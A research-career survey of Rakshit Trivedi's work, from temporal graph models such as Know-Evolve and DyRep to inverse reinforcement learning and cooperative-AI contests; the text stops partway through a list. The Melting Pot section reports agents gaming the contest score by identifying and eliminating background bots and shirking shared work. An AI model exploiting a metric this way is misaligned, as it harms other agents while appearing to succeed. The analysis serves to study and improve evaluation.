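# Rakshit Trivedi: a research career from changing networks to cooperative AI

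## 2017–2019: Career outline and the Georgia Tech work on changing networks

Rakshit Trivedi is a machine-learning researcher whose early papers predict events in networks that change over time and whose recent papers concern cooperation among AI agents. Trivedi completed a PhD at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) under Hongyuan Zha, with a dissertation titled *Learning dynamic processes over graphs*, dated 9 July 2020. Trivedi later became a postdoctoral associate in the Algorithmic Alignment Group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who runs the group, works on making AI systems behave in line with the goals and values of their users and of society. Trivedi describes the MIT research as focused on cooperative AI, alignment and multi-agent safety, and helped organise contests on cooperation among AI agents in 2023 and 2024. In March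 2024 the US National Academy of Sciences selected Trivedi as a Kavli Fellow.

A few terms recur throughout this work. A graph is a set of nodes (people, places, accounts) joined by edges, which represent relations or events. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model learns from data to represent a node. A temporal point process is a probability model of when events happen, given what has happened so far. Its central quantity is the intensity, the expected rate of events at a particular moment, given that history. The later papers also use reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect more reward. They study mixed-motive settings, where agents' goals partly conflict but all can gain from cooperating.

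### Know-Evolve

A temporal knowledge graph stores facts that each have a subject, a relation, an object and a time stamp, such as "country A threatened country B on 3 May" from a news archive. Most earlier methods for predicting missing facts treated the graph as a fixed snapshot. *Know-Evolve* (Trivedi et al., 2017) treated each fact as an event in a temporal point process, so that one model could estimate both which fact comes next and when. Trivedi wrote the paper with Hanjun Dai, Yichen Wang and Le Song, all at Georgia Tech, and it appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

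The model begins with a score for how well two entities fit together in a given relation. Each entity has an embedding, v, and each relation r has its own square table of learned weights, R. The score is

g = vₛᵀ · Rᵣ · vₒ

where s marks the subject and o the object. In words, the model multiplies every number in the subject's embedding by every number in the object's, weights each product by the matching entry in the relation's table, and adds everything up. The same two countries can therefore score high for "threaten" and low for "provide aid".

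That score sets the intensity of the fact:

λ(t) = exp(g) · (t − t₀)

Here t₀ is the last time before t at which either entity took part in any event. The exponential keeps the intensity positive. The second factor makes the intensity start at zero and rise linearly until either entity takes part in another event, when it resets to zero. Statisticians call this a Rayleigh process.

If a stands for exp(g) and t is the time since the last event, the intensity is a·t, the chance that the fact has still not occurred by time t is exp(−a·t²/2), and the expected wait is the square root of π/(2a). For an invented value of a, 0.02 per hour squared, the expected wait is about 8.9 hours. If the two entities grow more compatible and a quadruples to 0.08, the wait halves to about 4.4 hours. Because a is the exponential of the score g, quadrupling it takes a rise of only about 1.4 in g. The calculation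 assumes that neither entity takes part in any other event in the meantime.

To predict which fact comes next, the model takes a query with the object missing, tries every entity in the gap, and ranks them by probability density. This density is the intensity at that moment times the chance that the fact has not already happened. Past a certain point, a higher score lowers a candidate's rank, because an event with such a high score would probably have happened already.

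After each event, the model updates only the embeddings of the two entities involved. Each update has a drift term, proportional to the time since the entity's previous event, that represents outside influences. It also has a recurrent term that combines the entity's last embedding, the other party's most recent embedding, and a fixed vector for the relation in the entity's previous event. Over many events, each embedding accumulates a compressed history of whom the entity interacted with and how.

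Training adjusts the weights to give high intensity to events that happened and low intensity to those that did not. Summing over every non-event would require checking all pairs of entities for all relations, so the model samples non-events from each batch of events. Training processes the events in one global order because splitting the record into separate sequences would break the links between entities.

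Trivedi and colleagues tested Know-Evolve on two archives of political events. The version of GDELT (Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone) they used held about 31 million events among 14,018 entities, with 20 relations and time stamps every 15 minutes. ICEWS (Integrated Crisis Early Warning System) supplied about 670,000 events from 2014 among 12,498 entities, with 260 relations and daily time stamps. For predicting facts, they compared Know-Evolve with five methods that ignore time: RESCAL, Neural Tensor Network, ER-MLP, TransE and TransR. For predicting times, they built two baselines from existing point-process models. Know-Evolve beat all of them. It had 1.63 million parameters on GDELT, close to the 1.60 million of the much simpler RESCAL.

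The model ranked the correct object first in two case studies from July 2015, while competing methods ranked it below 250th. One case was an assault event linking Cairo to Croatia, and the other was a cooperation event linking Colombia to Ottawa. Both were hand-picked, so they are more useful as illustrations of the idea than as tests of how well it works.

Know-Evolve had a built-in advantage in these tests because it kept updating its embeddings with each true event in the test period, while the competitors were not updated. To check how much this mattered, the group retrained competitors on a window that moved forward two weeks at a time. Their performance stopped decaying over the test period, but Know-Evolve still performed better.

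### DyRep

Know-Evolve models all events on the same time scale. In a social network, this misses the difference between becoming friends, which has a lasting effect on the network's structure, and sending a message, which is a passing event. Trivedi, Mehrdad Farajtabar, Prasenjeet Biswal and Zha built a model around that difference in *DyRep* (2019). All four listed Georgia Tech as their affiliation in an earlier preprint, *Representation Learning over Dynamic Graphs* (2018), but Farajtabar was at DeepMind by the time the paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2019.

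DyRep has two processes that affect each other only through the nodes' embeddings. Association events create lasting ties, and communication events are temporary interactions, which may occur between nodes with no tie. A new tie changes the embeddings of the two nodes, which changes how likely they are to interact. Interactions also change the embeddings, which affects future ties.

For two nodes u and v and an event type k, the model joins the two embeddings end to end, takes a weighted sum x with weights specific to that event type, and converts it into an intensity:

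λₖ = ψₖ · log(1 + exp(x/ψₖ))

This function keeps the intensity positive. It is near zero when x is very negative and close to x when x is large. The model learns a separate ψ for ties and for interactions, so the two can run at different speeds. Unlike Know-Evolve's formula, this one has no factor for elapsed time, so the intensity between two nodes changes only when an event changes one of their embeddings. The weighted sum is also cruder than Know-Evolve's score because it adds a contribution from u to one from v without multiplying them. As a result, at any moment the intensity ranks possible partners in the same order for every node. What two nodes have in common affects the intensity only indirectly, mainly through how the embeddings evolve.

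When u and v take part in an event, v's new embedding combines three inputs (and u's update mirrors it):

- v's own previous embedding, so that a node moves from where it was and does not jump at random;
- the time since v's last event, as a stand-in for outside influences;
- a summary of u's neighbours, which reaches v through u.

DyRep goes furthest beyond Know-Evolve in its summary of a node's neighbours, since Know-Evolve uses only the two parties to an event. Some neighbours matter more than others, and their importance shifts, so DyRep keeps a running table of the strength of each tie. All of a node's ties start equal. When two tied nodes interact, DyRep resets the entry for their tie to a base level plus the current intensity between them. When a node gains a new tie, the base level falls for its other ties, because the node now has more ties. An interaction between nodes with no tie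 does not change the table.

In an invented example, a node has four neighbours, each with strength 0.25, and gains a fifth when the intensity is 0.3. The base level drops to 0.2, the new tie gets 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and after rescaling so that the strengths sum to one, the new neighbour has 0.38 and each old one 0.15. The model then applies a softmax, a standard function that turns numbers into shares, which gives the new neighbour 24% of the attention and each old one 19%. In a case like this, the mechanism gives recent and active ties somewhat more weight in the summary.

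Trivedi and colleagues used two quite different datasets. Social Evolution, from the MIT Human Dynamics Lab, covers 83 people and about 2 million interactions, and the number of ties grew from 376 to 791. The GitHub dataset covers 12,328 accounts and about 605,000 interactions, and the number of ties grew from 70,640 to 166,565. The researchers compared their method's link predictions with those of Know-Evolve, DynGem, DynTrd, GraphSage and Node2Vec.

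In predicting new ties on Social Evolution, DyRep ranked the correct node 11.1 on average, against 13.5 for the best competitor. Three of the five competitors averaged between 40.6 and 42.7, about the same as ordering the 83 nodes at random. On GitHub, DyRep's average rank for new ties was 2,723, against 3,007 for the best competitor, which is better than chance but far from a usable forecast. For interactions on GitHub, DyRep only matched Know-Evolve and GraphSage on average rank, though it put the correct node in the top ten more often.

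The gains in predicting when an event would occur were larger. On Social Evolution, DyRep's average error was 23.4 hours, against 129.2 for Know-Evolve and 1,179.7 for a multi-dimensional Hawkes process, an older type of point process in which past events raise the rate of future ones. On GitHub, the corresponding errors were 110.3, 301.4 and 1,917.3 hours. DyRep can add nodes and ties but not remove them, partly because data with exact deletion times is hard to find.

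### How the results have fared

The most damaging criticism of Know-Evolve came in a paper on a rival model, *Recurrent Event Network* (Jin, Qu and colleagues, 2019), which reported a fault in how Know-Evolve handles simultaneous events. Suppose a country takes part in two events on the same day. Once the model has processed one of them, the last event time t₀ equals the current time t, so the factor (t − t₀) is zero and every candidate has an intensity of zero. According to Jin and colleagues, the published code then ranked all the tied entities first, including the correct one, so the prediction was scored as perfect even though the model had not distinguished between the candidates.

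The 2017 Know-Evolve paper defines t₀ as strictly earlier than t, so the equation read literally never gives zero. A zero can arise when software processes events with the same time stamp one after another. Such events are common in the ICEWS data, which averages more than 1,800 events per daily time stamp, and active countries appear in many of those events.

Jin and colleagues repaired the code by giving tied entities their average rank and reran the model. They also tried hybrids that kept the embedding updates of Know-Evolve and DyRep but replaced the scoring step with their own small neural network (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP). The measure is mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of one divided by the rank of the correct answer. It is given as a percentage, so 100 would mean the correct answer always came first.

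| Model | ICEWS 2018 | GDELT | ICEWS 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know-Evolve, repaired | 3.27 | 2.43 | 1.42 |
| Know-Evolve + MLP | 9.29 | 22.78 | 22.89 |
| DyRep + MLP | 9.86 | 23.94 | 24.61 |
| ConvE (ignores time) | 36.85 | 35.56 | 40.46 |
| Recurrent Event Network | 42.93 | 40.42 | 45.71 |

The ICEWS 2014 column uses Know-Evolve's own training and test split, so its low score of 1.42 is hard to attribute to the choice of data. The score rose to 22.89 with a new scoring step, which suggests that the embeddings held useful information that the intensity formula did not extract. But ConvE, which does not model time, did far better than either hybrid.

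Some of the gap may come from the test itself. Jin and colleagues asked for forecasts several steps ahead without revealing what had happened in between, but both Georgia Tech models are designed to receive each true event before predicting the next. The group counted that dependence as a second weakness, since a real forecaster would not know the intervening events. Know-Evolve's published rankings on these archives seem unreliable. The ranking problem does not affect its time predictions, which do not pass through the ranking step. DyRep's intensity has no elapsed-time factor and cannot collapse to zero in the same way.

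*Towards Better Evaluation for Dynamic Link Prediction* (Poursafaei, Huang and colleagues, 2022) raised a broader doubt about the tests the whole field used. It introduced EdgeBank, a baseline that does no learning and predicts that any edge it has seen before will occur again. EdgeBank did surprisingly well against five learned models, including DyRep. In the usual test, a model must tell real edges from random pairs of nodes. In a sparse graph, a random pair has almost never interacted before, so remembering past edges is nearly enough to do well. When Poursafaei and colleagues instead drew the false edges from pairs that had interacted in the past, the learned models' scores fell, their ranking changed, and EdgeBank came second overall.

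DyRep's 2019 test ranked the true partner against the other nodes in the graph, which is harder than beating one random pair. But Social Evolution, one of its datasets, is easy to predict by remembering past edges. The version that Poursafaei and colleagues examined has about 2.1 million events on only 4,486 distinct edges, and DyRep was not compared with a simple lookup. Know-Evolve included a more direct test. On a 500-entity subset of GDELT, it separated facts that had occurred in training from new ones, which made up 40% to 60% of each test window, and its model beat the Neural Tensor Network on both. If the published code produced those rankings, though, the problem with ties affects them too.

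Later work has not settled how much learning adds. *HyperEvent* (2025) describes EdgeBank as far behind modern learned models on several datasets. On a current benchmark built from ICEWS, the kind of data Know-Evolve used, *EdgeReMIND* (2026) reports a mean reciprocal rank of 0.269 from memorisation features alone and 0.270 after training. The benefit of learning seems to depend largely on how often events repeat in a dataset.

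Researchers still use DyRep as a baseline. *FOS* (2025), a benchmark for predicting links between scientific fields, includes it, and *Dynamic Graph World Modelling* (2026) has it among eleven baselines on 12 datasets. However, it is no longer the leading model. *Do Temporal Link Predictors Need Learned Memory?* (2026) collected strong neural scores for nine datasets from the Temporal Graph Benchmark, and these came from four newer models: TPNet, GraphMixer, CRAFT and TNCN.

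In *TTGBench*, Ma, Liu and Wu (2026) tested DyRep and 16 other methods on six datasets where almost every edge is new, so EdgeBank fails. Graph models of DyRep's type predicted links well but usually failed to track changes in a node's own label, such as a customer's shifting tastes. Methods that use a large language model for prediction showed the opposite pattern.

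## 2018–2023: From predicting networks to modelling the agents in them

Know-Evolve and DyRep predict which event will come next, but they do not model why anyone acts. While still at Georgia Tech, Trivedi also worked on models in which people or organisations choose actions to gain a reward, and their choices produce a network or a crowd pattern. The aim is to infer the reward from the data. This work began in 2017, the year of Know-Evolve, and overlapped with his work on changing networks.

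### Mean field games

In a game with hundreds of players, each player's best move quickly becomes too hard to compute because it depends on what all the others do. A mean field game replaces the other players with the share of players in each possible situation. A driver choosing a route, for example, needs to know how busy each road is but not who is on it. Each player responds to the shares, and the responses together produce the next set of shares. The theory assumes a population so large that no single player can noticeably change the shares.

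Most earlier research on these games used invented rewards and toy problems. In *Learning Deep Mean Field Games for Modeling Large Population Behavior* (2017), Yang, Ye and colleagues including Trivedi and Zha instead learned the reward from the behaviour of real Twitter users. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2018.

In this model, each situation is a topic that people post about. If πᵢ is the share of people on topic i, and Pᵢⱼ is the fraction of them who switch to topic j in the next hour, the new share on topic j is

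πⱼ(next) = Σᵢ πᵢ · Pᵢⱼ

Suppose 60% of people are on topic A and 40% on topic B. If 10% of the people on A switch to B and 30% of those on B switch to A, topic A's share rises to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66%. The game is in equilibrium when the people on each topic cannot increase their expected total reward by changing their own switching rates.

Yang and colleagues proved that a special case of this game is equivalent to a problem with a single decision-maker, who observes all the shares, sets all the switching rates and collects the population's average reward. The proof requires that the reward of people on a topic not depend on the rates that people on other topics choose at the same moment, though it may depend on the current shares and their own switching rates. This condition removes some of the strategic interaction, but it lets researchers use inverse reinforcement learning, which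 infers the reward that would explain observed behaviour. The group assumed that each extra unit of total reward makes a day's pattern about 2.7 times as likely. They then trained a neural network to find a reward under which the recorded days were likely.

The data covered 406 active Twitter users in Atlanta over 27 days. Every hour from 9 am to midnight, the researchers recorded how many users had responded to each of 14 trending topics, how many had responded to none, and how users moved between topics. They trained the model on 21 days and tested it on the other six. Starting from the morning's shares of users, it predicted the final shares with 58% less error than vector autoregression, a standard method that predicts each series from the past values of all of them. Its error averaged over the day was 40% lower.

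The autoregression was a fairly weak baseline. It used 18 hours of past data for 15 series, so it had about 4,050 coefficients to estimate from only 336 hourly observations. In the game model, a single learned number controlled how strongly switching depended on differences in popularity. The learned reward was highest when people moved towards topics that were already popular, which is plausible, but Yang and colleagues acknowledged that more evidence was needed to connect this reward to the users' actual goals.

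### The dissertation's two questions

Trivedi organised the 2020 dissertation around two questions: how networks come into existence, and how they evolve over time. Classical tools from network science and game theory are easy to interpret, but they rest on hand-made assumptions and do not learn from data. The dissertation tried to build their insights into models that do learn. It has four parts:

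- LinkNBed, which appeared at a computational linguistics conference in 2018, learns embeddings from several knowledge graphs at once while working out which entries in different graphs refer to the same entity.
- DyRep deals with how networks evolve.
- GraphOpt looks for a single objective that could explain how a whole network formed.
- The network emergence game gives each node its own goals.

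GraphOpt and the network emergence game address how networks form, shifting the focus from the network to whoever builds it. Both projects use inverse reinforcement learning, as the Twitter work does, and the same US National Science Foundation grant supported all three.

### GraphOpt

In many real networks, a few nodes have very many connections, and network scientists have long disagreed about why. One explanation is chance, with new nodes tending to attach to already popular ones. Another is optimisation, with nodes trading off popularity against similarity when they choose partners. Both can produce the same pattern. *GraphOpt* (Trivedi, Yang and Zha, ICML 2020) took the optimisation view and tried to recover the unknown objective from a finished graph.

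GraphOpt builds a graph one edge at a time:

1. The graph starts with all its nodes and no edges.
2. A graph neural network, which updates each node's embedding with information from its neighbours, summarises the graph so far.
3. A policy (the rule that chooses actions) uses this summary to produce two lists of numbers, with some randomness. The node whose embedding best matches each list becomes one end of a new edge.
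4. A reward function scores the resulting graph, and the process returns to step 2.

The policy produces two short lists instead of choosing directly among all possible pairs, so its output stays the same size however large the graph is.

Training alternates between the reward and the policy. The reward function changes so that the real graph scores higher than the graphs the policy builds, and the policy changes so that its own graphs score higher. If G is the real graph, V its nodes, F the objective and Π the construction procedure, the quantity at stake is

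F(G) − F(Π(V))

Training updates F to widen this gap and Π to close it. Ideally, it ends with graphs that no available objective can distinguish from the real one.

Inverse reinforcement learning normally needs recordings of an expert at work, but the researchers had only the finished graph, so they put its edges into many random orders and treated each ordering as an expert demonstration. GraphOpt therefore learns nothing about the order in which the edges really formed, which is the information DyRep depends on. It also cannot identify the true objective, since many objectives could lead to the same graph. Trivedi and colleagues claimed only that optimising the learned objective produces graphs with similar properties.

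Their main test was whether a reward learned on one graph would help build another. They learned a reward from Cora-ML, a network of citations between papers, and kept it fixed while training a new policy on the nodes of CiteSeer, another citation network. For comparison, they ran the Cora-ML policy on CiteSeer without further training. In the table, a triangle is three nodes that all link to one another, and the clustering coefficient measures how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other.

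| Graph | Triangles | Clustering coefficient | Most links at one node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real CiteSeer | 3,501 | 0.141 | 99 |
| Transferred reward, new policy | 2,848 | 0.098 | 81 |
| Transferred policy, no new training | 2,234 | 0.084 | 71 |

The transferred reward gave a closer match on all three measures, although the graphs still had about a fifth fewer triangles than the real one. The test would have been more convincing with a third policy, trained on CiteSeer with a simple hand-written reward. Without it, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from this particular reward and how much from extra training on the new nodes.

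### The network emergence game

GraphOpt has a single builder that sees the whole graph. In a trade network, however, each country chooses partners in its own interest and may know little beyond its existing partners. *Learning Strategic Network Emergence Games* (Trivedi and Zha, 2020) therefore makes every node an agent that has its own payoff and sees only its neighbours. The survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) classes the paper among network games, in which a network connects self-interested agents.

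At each step, every agent announces a list of numbers, a, that represents the partner it wants. The model multiplies two agents' lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and turns the sum into a link probability:

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−aᵢ · aⱼ))

The two agents are linked in the next step if this probability is above 0.5, which happens when the sum is positive. For instance, the lists (1, 0.5) and (0.8, −0.2) give a sum of 0.7 and a probability of 0.67, so the agents are linked. If the second agent changes its list to (−0.5, 0.2), the sum becomes −0.4, the probability drops to 0.40 and the link breaks. Trivedi and Zha interpreted this as mutual consent.

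Each agent chooses an action with a probability proportional to exp(λ × expected payoff), given what the others do. When λ is zero, agents act at random, and as λ grows, they come closer to always choosing the best action. If one action pays one unit more than another, it is 2.7 times as likely when λ is 1 and about 20 times as likely when λ is 3. This is more realistic than assuming perfect rationality, and it makes training easier because behaviour changes gradually with payoffs instead of switching suddenly.

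As in GraphOpt, the demonstrations were random orderings of the real edges. Real networks have no known payoff to compare with the learned one, so Trivedi and Zha tested the method on five artificial agents with a known payoff, defined as the benefits of each link weighed against its costs. The correlation between the learned and true payoffs averaged 0.82 and ranged from 0.68 to 0.93 across the agents, though five agents is a small sample.

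The researchers also tested whether the learned payoffs reflect more than a network's shape. In a well-known network of 34 members of a karate club, they swapped the club's two leaders with followers, leaving the pattern of links unchanged. The learned payoffs fell sharply for both leaders and followers.

On real trade data, the learned payoffs also carried over to new agents. In the appendix to *Learning Strategic Network Emergence Games*, Trivedi and Zha define a link as trade worth more than $1 billion in each direction. They learned a payoff from one group of countries and used it to train a policy for a separate group. That policy recovered 81% of the second group's links, compared with 87% when both the payoff and the policy were learned from the second group, and 62% when the first group's policy was reused without retraining. These percentages don't account for any false links the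 policies added.

According to NeurIPS's meta-review (2020), the reviewers thought the paper's technical contribution was strong, but all found the text difficult to understand. The bibliography includes a 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning with Hadfield-Menell as first author, an early connection to Trivedi's later work at MIT.

### Harvard and the design of incentives

Trivedi gave Georgia Tech as an affiliation on both 2020 papers. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, December 2021) instead lists Trivedi at Harvard University, with an email address at its engineering school.

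This confirms a Harvard affiliation but not a job title, a supervisor or dates. The most likely host is David Parkes, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI and economics. Trivedi and Parkes published together in 2022, and Parkes's CV (2026) lists a joint paper from 2025. The *People* page of EconCS, Harvard's economics and computation group, does not list Trivedi among its postdocs, but its latest dated entry is from January 2020, so the page probably predates Trivedi's arrival. Neither a postdoctoral position under Parkes nor the date of Trivedi's move to MIT is confirmed.

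GraphOpt and the network emergence game infer the rewards behind observed behaviour. In the incentive paper, which appeared at the multi-agent systems conference AAMAS in 2022, a central designer instead changes the rewards to get better behaviour. Yang and colleagues had in mind AI agents that separate, self-interested owners develop and deploy in a shared environment. They described the work as part of "Cooperative AI", then a recent name for research on agents' social abilities and on institutions that improve social welfare.

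An obvious approach is to make the designer another reinforcement-learning agent that tries out incentives and keeps those that work. The trouble is timing. An incentive changes what agents do only after they have learned from it, so the designer's score in the current round of play contains no information about the incentives it has just set. The method in the paper, MetaGrad, deals with this by working through the agents' learning:

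1. The agents play a round, and each adjusts its policy to gain more reward, including the incentives.
2. The updated agents play again, and the designer measures social welfare.
3. The designer calculates how slightly different incentives would have changed each agent's adjustment, and how that would have changed welfare.
4. It adjusts the incentives in the direction that raises welfare, after allowing for their cost.

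If η stands for the designer's settings, θᵢ for agent i's policy after learning and W for welfare, the calculation in step 3 is the chain rule from calculus:

∂W/∂η = Σᵢ (∂θᵢ/∂η) · (∂W/∂θᵢ)

The clearest test was a game called Escape Room. An agent gains 10 points by leaving through a door, but the door opens only if enough other agents pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1 point. With five agents and two needed at the lever, the other three can leave and earn 30 points. Subtracting 2 for the lever and slightly more than 2 for the incentives gives a best possible total of just under 26. MetaGrad reached about 26. A designer using ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in only one of eight runs, and that run used the same random seed the researchers had used to tune the designer's settings.

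Results in a simulated economy were less clear-cut. Agents gathered resources, traded and built houses, while the designer set tax rates to maximise productivity multiplied by equality. MetaGrad scored higher than the US federal tax schedule on this measure, but with less equality and much higher taxes on the lowest income bracket. In one run, it first raised its score by taxing skilled agents until incomes were almost equal. Productivity then collapsed, and recovered only as the tax rates changed again. The outcome depends heavily on the designer's definition of welfare, which the method does not determine.

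MetaGrad also had direct access to every agent's policy and learning updates, which the owners of competing AI systems would be unlikely to give a regulator. Yang and colleagues suggested that a designer could instead build imitations of the agents from their behaviour.

### CrowdPlay and later graph papers

Inferring rewards works best with records of how people behave, but the network papers had to use randomly ordered edges. Gerstgrasser, Trivedi and Parkes built *CrowdPlay* (ICLR 2022), a system that collects demonstrations from large numbers of people in standard reinforcement-learning environments. They also studied how incentives and real-time feedback affect the quality of the data.

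The resulting dataset has more than 300 hours of people playing Atari 2600 games, according to the Farama Foundation's *The CrowdPlay Atari Dataset*. It includes games in which people played with each other or with AI agents. Some participants had instructions to behave in a particular way, such as staying on the left side of the screen. Recordings of these participants can serve as test cases for methods that learn from behaviour, because researchers know what the participants were trying to do, as the Farama Foundation's *CrowdPlay Usage Scenarios* explains. The real trade and citation networks had no known answer of this kind.

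Trivedi also kept publishing on graphs. *Temporal Dynamics-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Discrete-Time Dynamic Graph Models*, from the data-mining conference KDD in 2023, is about deliberate changes to a graph that cause prediction models to fail. *Diffuse, Sample, Project*, from ICML in 2024, is about generating graphs to a user's requirements. Both came out in the same years as the cooperation contests, which began with Melting Pot in 2023.

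## 2023–2025: Two contests to measure cooperation among AI agents

MetaGrad, the incentive-design method from 2021, needed a central designer who could change every agent's rewards. From 2023, Trivedi helped run two public contests about agents that meet strangers without anyone adjusting their rewards.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds and organises research on cooperation among AI systems, ran both contests with researchers from MIT, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The contests aimed to measure cooperative intelligence, which the organisers defined informally as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and with many kinds of partner. They based this on Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and added partners and social welfare. Of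 the two additions, welfare proved harder to score.

### The Melting Pot contest

The first contest took place at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023* (2023) lists Trivedi first among the organisers. The NeurIPS programme for the *Melting Pot Contest* session has Trivedi presenting the overview and announcing the winner. Trivedi is first author of the contest report and, with Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind, one of its two corresponding authors.

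Melting Pot is a Google DeepMind suite of simple two-dimensional game worlds, called substrates. The contest used four of them:

| Substrate | Players | Source of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 7 | Apples grow only if someone cleans the river, but only eating apples earns a reward |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Berries ripen faster when one colour dominates, but players prefer different colours |
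| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 8 | Players collect "cooperate" or "defect" tokens, then meet in pairs |
| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Players claim walls for reward, and can break into other rooms and eliminate their owners |

Each team submitted a focal population, the agents under test, for every substrate. In the tests, these agents met a background population of bots they had not trained with. A scenario combines a substrate with a particular background population, so Melting Pot tests how well agents cope with new partners in a familiar world. The agents saw only a small window of pixels around them and could communicate only through their actions.

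As Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Melting Pot Contest*, the organisers built the bots by rewarding them for particular events in the game, then combining the resulting behaviours with short scripts. One kind of bot in Clean Up cleans only when others are cleaning. In the prisoner's dilemma, some bots cooperate until another player has defected on them a set number of times, then defect for the rest of the game.

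Resident mode tests whether focal agents, who outnumber the bots, keep cooperating when a few visitors, who may be free riders, join them. In visitor mode, the focal agents are the minority and have to fit in with an established group. Teams had to prepare for both because some habits do much more harm when many agents share them. For example, one agent that never cleans the river does the group little harm, but if none of the agents clean it, there are no apples.

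The contest had three phases:

1. In the development phase, 73 teams submitted agents and received scores on 22 public scenarios. They could read the code of the bots in these scenarios.
2. For ten days, teams could submit agents to a sample of 12 hidden scenarios and adjust them in response to the scores. Twenty-three teams took part.
3. In the final phase, those 23 teams each chose up to three earlier submissions, which the organisers ran on all 51 hidden scenarios, for 80 episodes per scenario.

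The score for a scenario was the per-capita return of the focal population. If Rᵢ is the expected reward of agent i, and m of the N agents are focal, then

focal score = (1/m) · Σ Rᵢ, summed over the m focal agents

social welfare = Σ Rᵢ, summed over all N agents

The organisers rescaled the focal scores so that 0 matched the worst published baseline and 1 the best, then averaged them over scenarios and substrates. Social welfare affected the choice of scenarios but not the ranking. The organisers used only scenarios where an agent could achieve its goals while promoting welfare. But an agent might also be able to achieve its goals by harming others, and the score did not discourage that.

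### Winning without cooperating

The contest attracted more than 600 participants. Eight of the 23 finalists beat the best baseline on the hidden scenarios. Their methods ranged from reinforcement learning with modified rewards to rules written by hand. A team called Marlshmallows won first place with a set of hard-coded policies, one for each substrate.

Much of the winning code deals with telling teammates from bots. In Territory: Rooms, each focal agent starts with a fixed routine of turning and firing the beam that claims walls. The agents treat any neighbour that doesn't perform the same routine as a bot, and try to get within range and shoot it. In Clean Up, the agents line up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others in the line only harvest. The cleaners stop cleaning when they have seen enough other players in the water, which leaves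 the work to any bots that clean.

Other teams saw the same opportunity. MeltingTeam, which used reinforcement learning, thought the ideal strategy in the prisoner's dilemma was to cooperate with focal agents and defect against the bots. But it could not reliably tell the two apart using the images, so it trained its agents simply to cooperate.

When the organisers watched recordings of the top entries, they saw two focal agents in one recording kill the only background agent and then share its territory. An invented three-player example shows why the scoring rewarded this. If all three share, each gets 10, but if two focal agents kill the third, they get 14 each and it gets nothing.

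| | Focal score | Total welfare | Background agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three share | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Two eliminate the third | 14 | 28 | 0 |

The focal score rises by 40% while the group as a whole becomes worse off. Teams with high focal returns often left the background agents with low returns, especially when the teams used hand-written rules.

Trivedi and colleagues drew three lessons:

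- Hand-written policies overfitted to the focal score more than learned ones did. The organisers had assumed that learning agents would not exploit the difference between focal and background players, and had not planned for people who would program that in.
- Ranking teams separately on each substrate would have stopped them from winning through a few very good results. The top two teams did extremely well on some substrates and badly on others. The hidden scenarios may also have been too similar to the public ones.
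- Several measures of social welfare would have been better than a single focal score.

The third lesson matters even if a contest is scored on total welfare. Suppose the two attackers in the example got 16 each instead of 14. Total welfare would be 32, higher than the 30 from sharing, so ranking entries by total welfare would still favour the killing. Nash welfare, one of the alternatives the organisers mention, multiplies the players' returns together, which gives 1,000 for sharing and zero for the killing.

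### What the high scores measured

In *Beyond the high score* (2025), Tešić, Zhao, Trivedi, Leibo and one other researcher used the results to study which social abilities the entries had. They started with 16 labels that the organisers had attached to the hidden scenarios, each marking whether success required a particular kind of cooperation. They dropped three labels that exactly duplicated others and six that were not associated with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder. The remaining seven were accepting newcomers, being a visitor, time pressure, following conventions, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity.

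For each entry, the model estimates an ability θ for each of the seven demands, and one base chance ρ that stands in wherever a demand is absent. It predicts the score by multiplying seven numbers:

predicted score = λ₁ · λ₂ · … · λ₇

where λⱼ = θⱼ if the scenario has demand j, and λⱼ = ρ if it does not

Because the numbers are multiplied, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another that the scenario requires. In the published estimates, one entry from the top-ranked Team 1 has a base chance of 0.837 and a reciprocity of 0.416, while one from Team 4 has 0.806 and 0.834. In a scenario with none of the seven demands, the model predicts 0.837⁷ = 0.29 for Team 1's entry and 0.806⁷ = 0.22 for Team 4's, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the scenario requires only reciprocity, Team 4's entry is predicted to score higher, at 0.23 against 0.14.

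The same pattern appeared among other entries. Higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues concluded that the leading teams plausibly gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation. This applied to the hard-coded winner and to several entries with learned policies.

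The conclusion depends partly on how the group chose the seven demands. A scenario could count as having no demands even if the organisers had given it one of the six discarded labels, meaning they judged that it required some form of cooperation. The high base chances may therefore include some cooperative skill that the model does not measure. The group pointed out that some demands occurred in only a few scenarios, which makes the matching abilities hard to estimate, and that it had tested the method on only one suite. The model also does not account for differences between substrates, although the top two teams owed their rank to a few substrates.

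### The Concordia contest

The second contest, at NeurIPS in 2024, used agents built on a language model instead of agents in pixel worlds. Trivedi was again an organiser, listed second in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* (2024). A report followed in December 2025, with Chandler Smith of the foundation as lead author and Trivedi among the many co-authors.

Concordia is a framework for text-based worlds that work like a tabletop role-playing game. Each agent reads a description of its surroundings and writes what it wants to do. A game master, also run by a language model, decides what happens as a result. The contest had five substrates:

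- In Reality Show, contestants talk and then play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma.
- In Pub Coordination, friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same one, and some pubs close unexpectedly.
- In Haggling, merchants bargain over the price of fruit.
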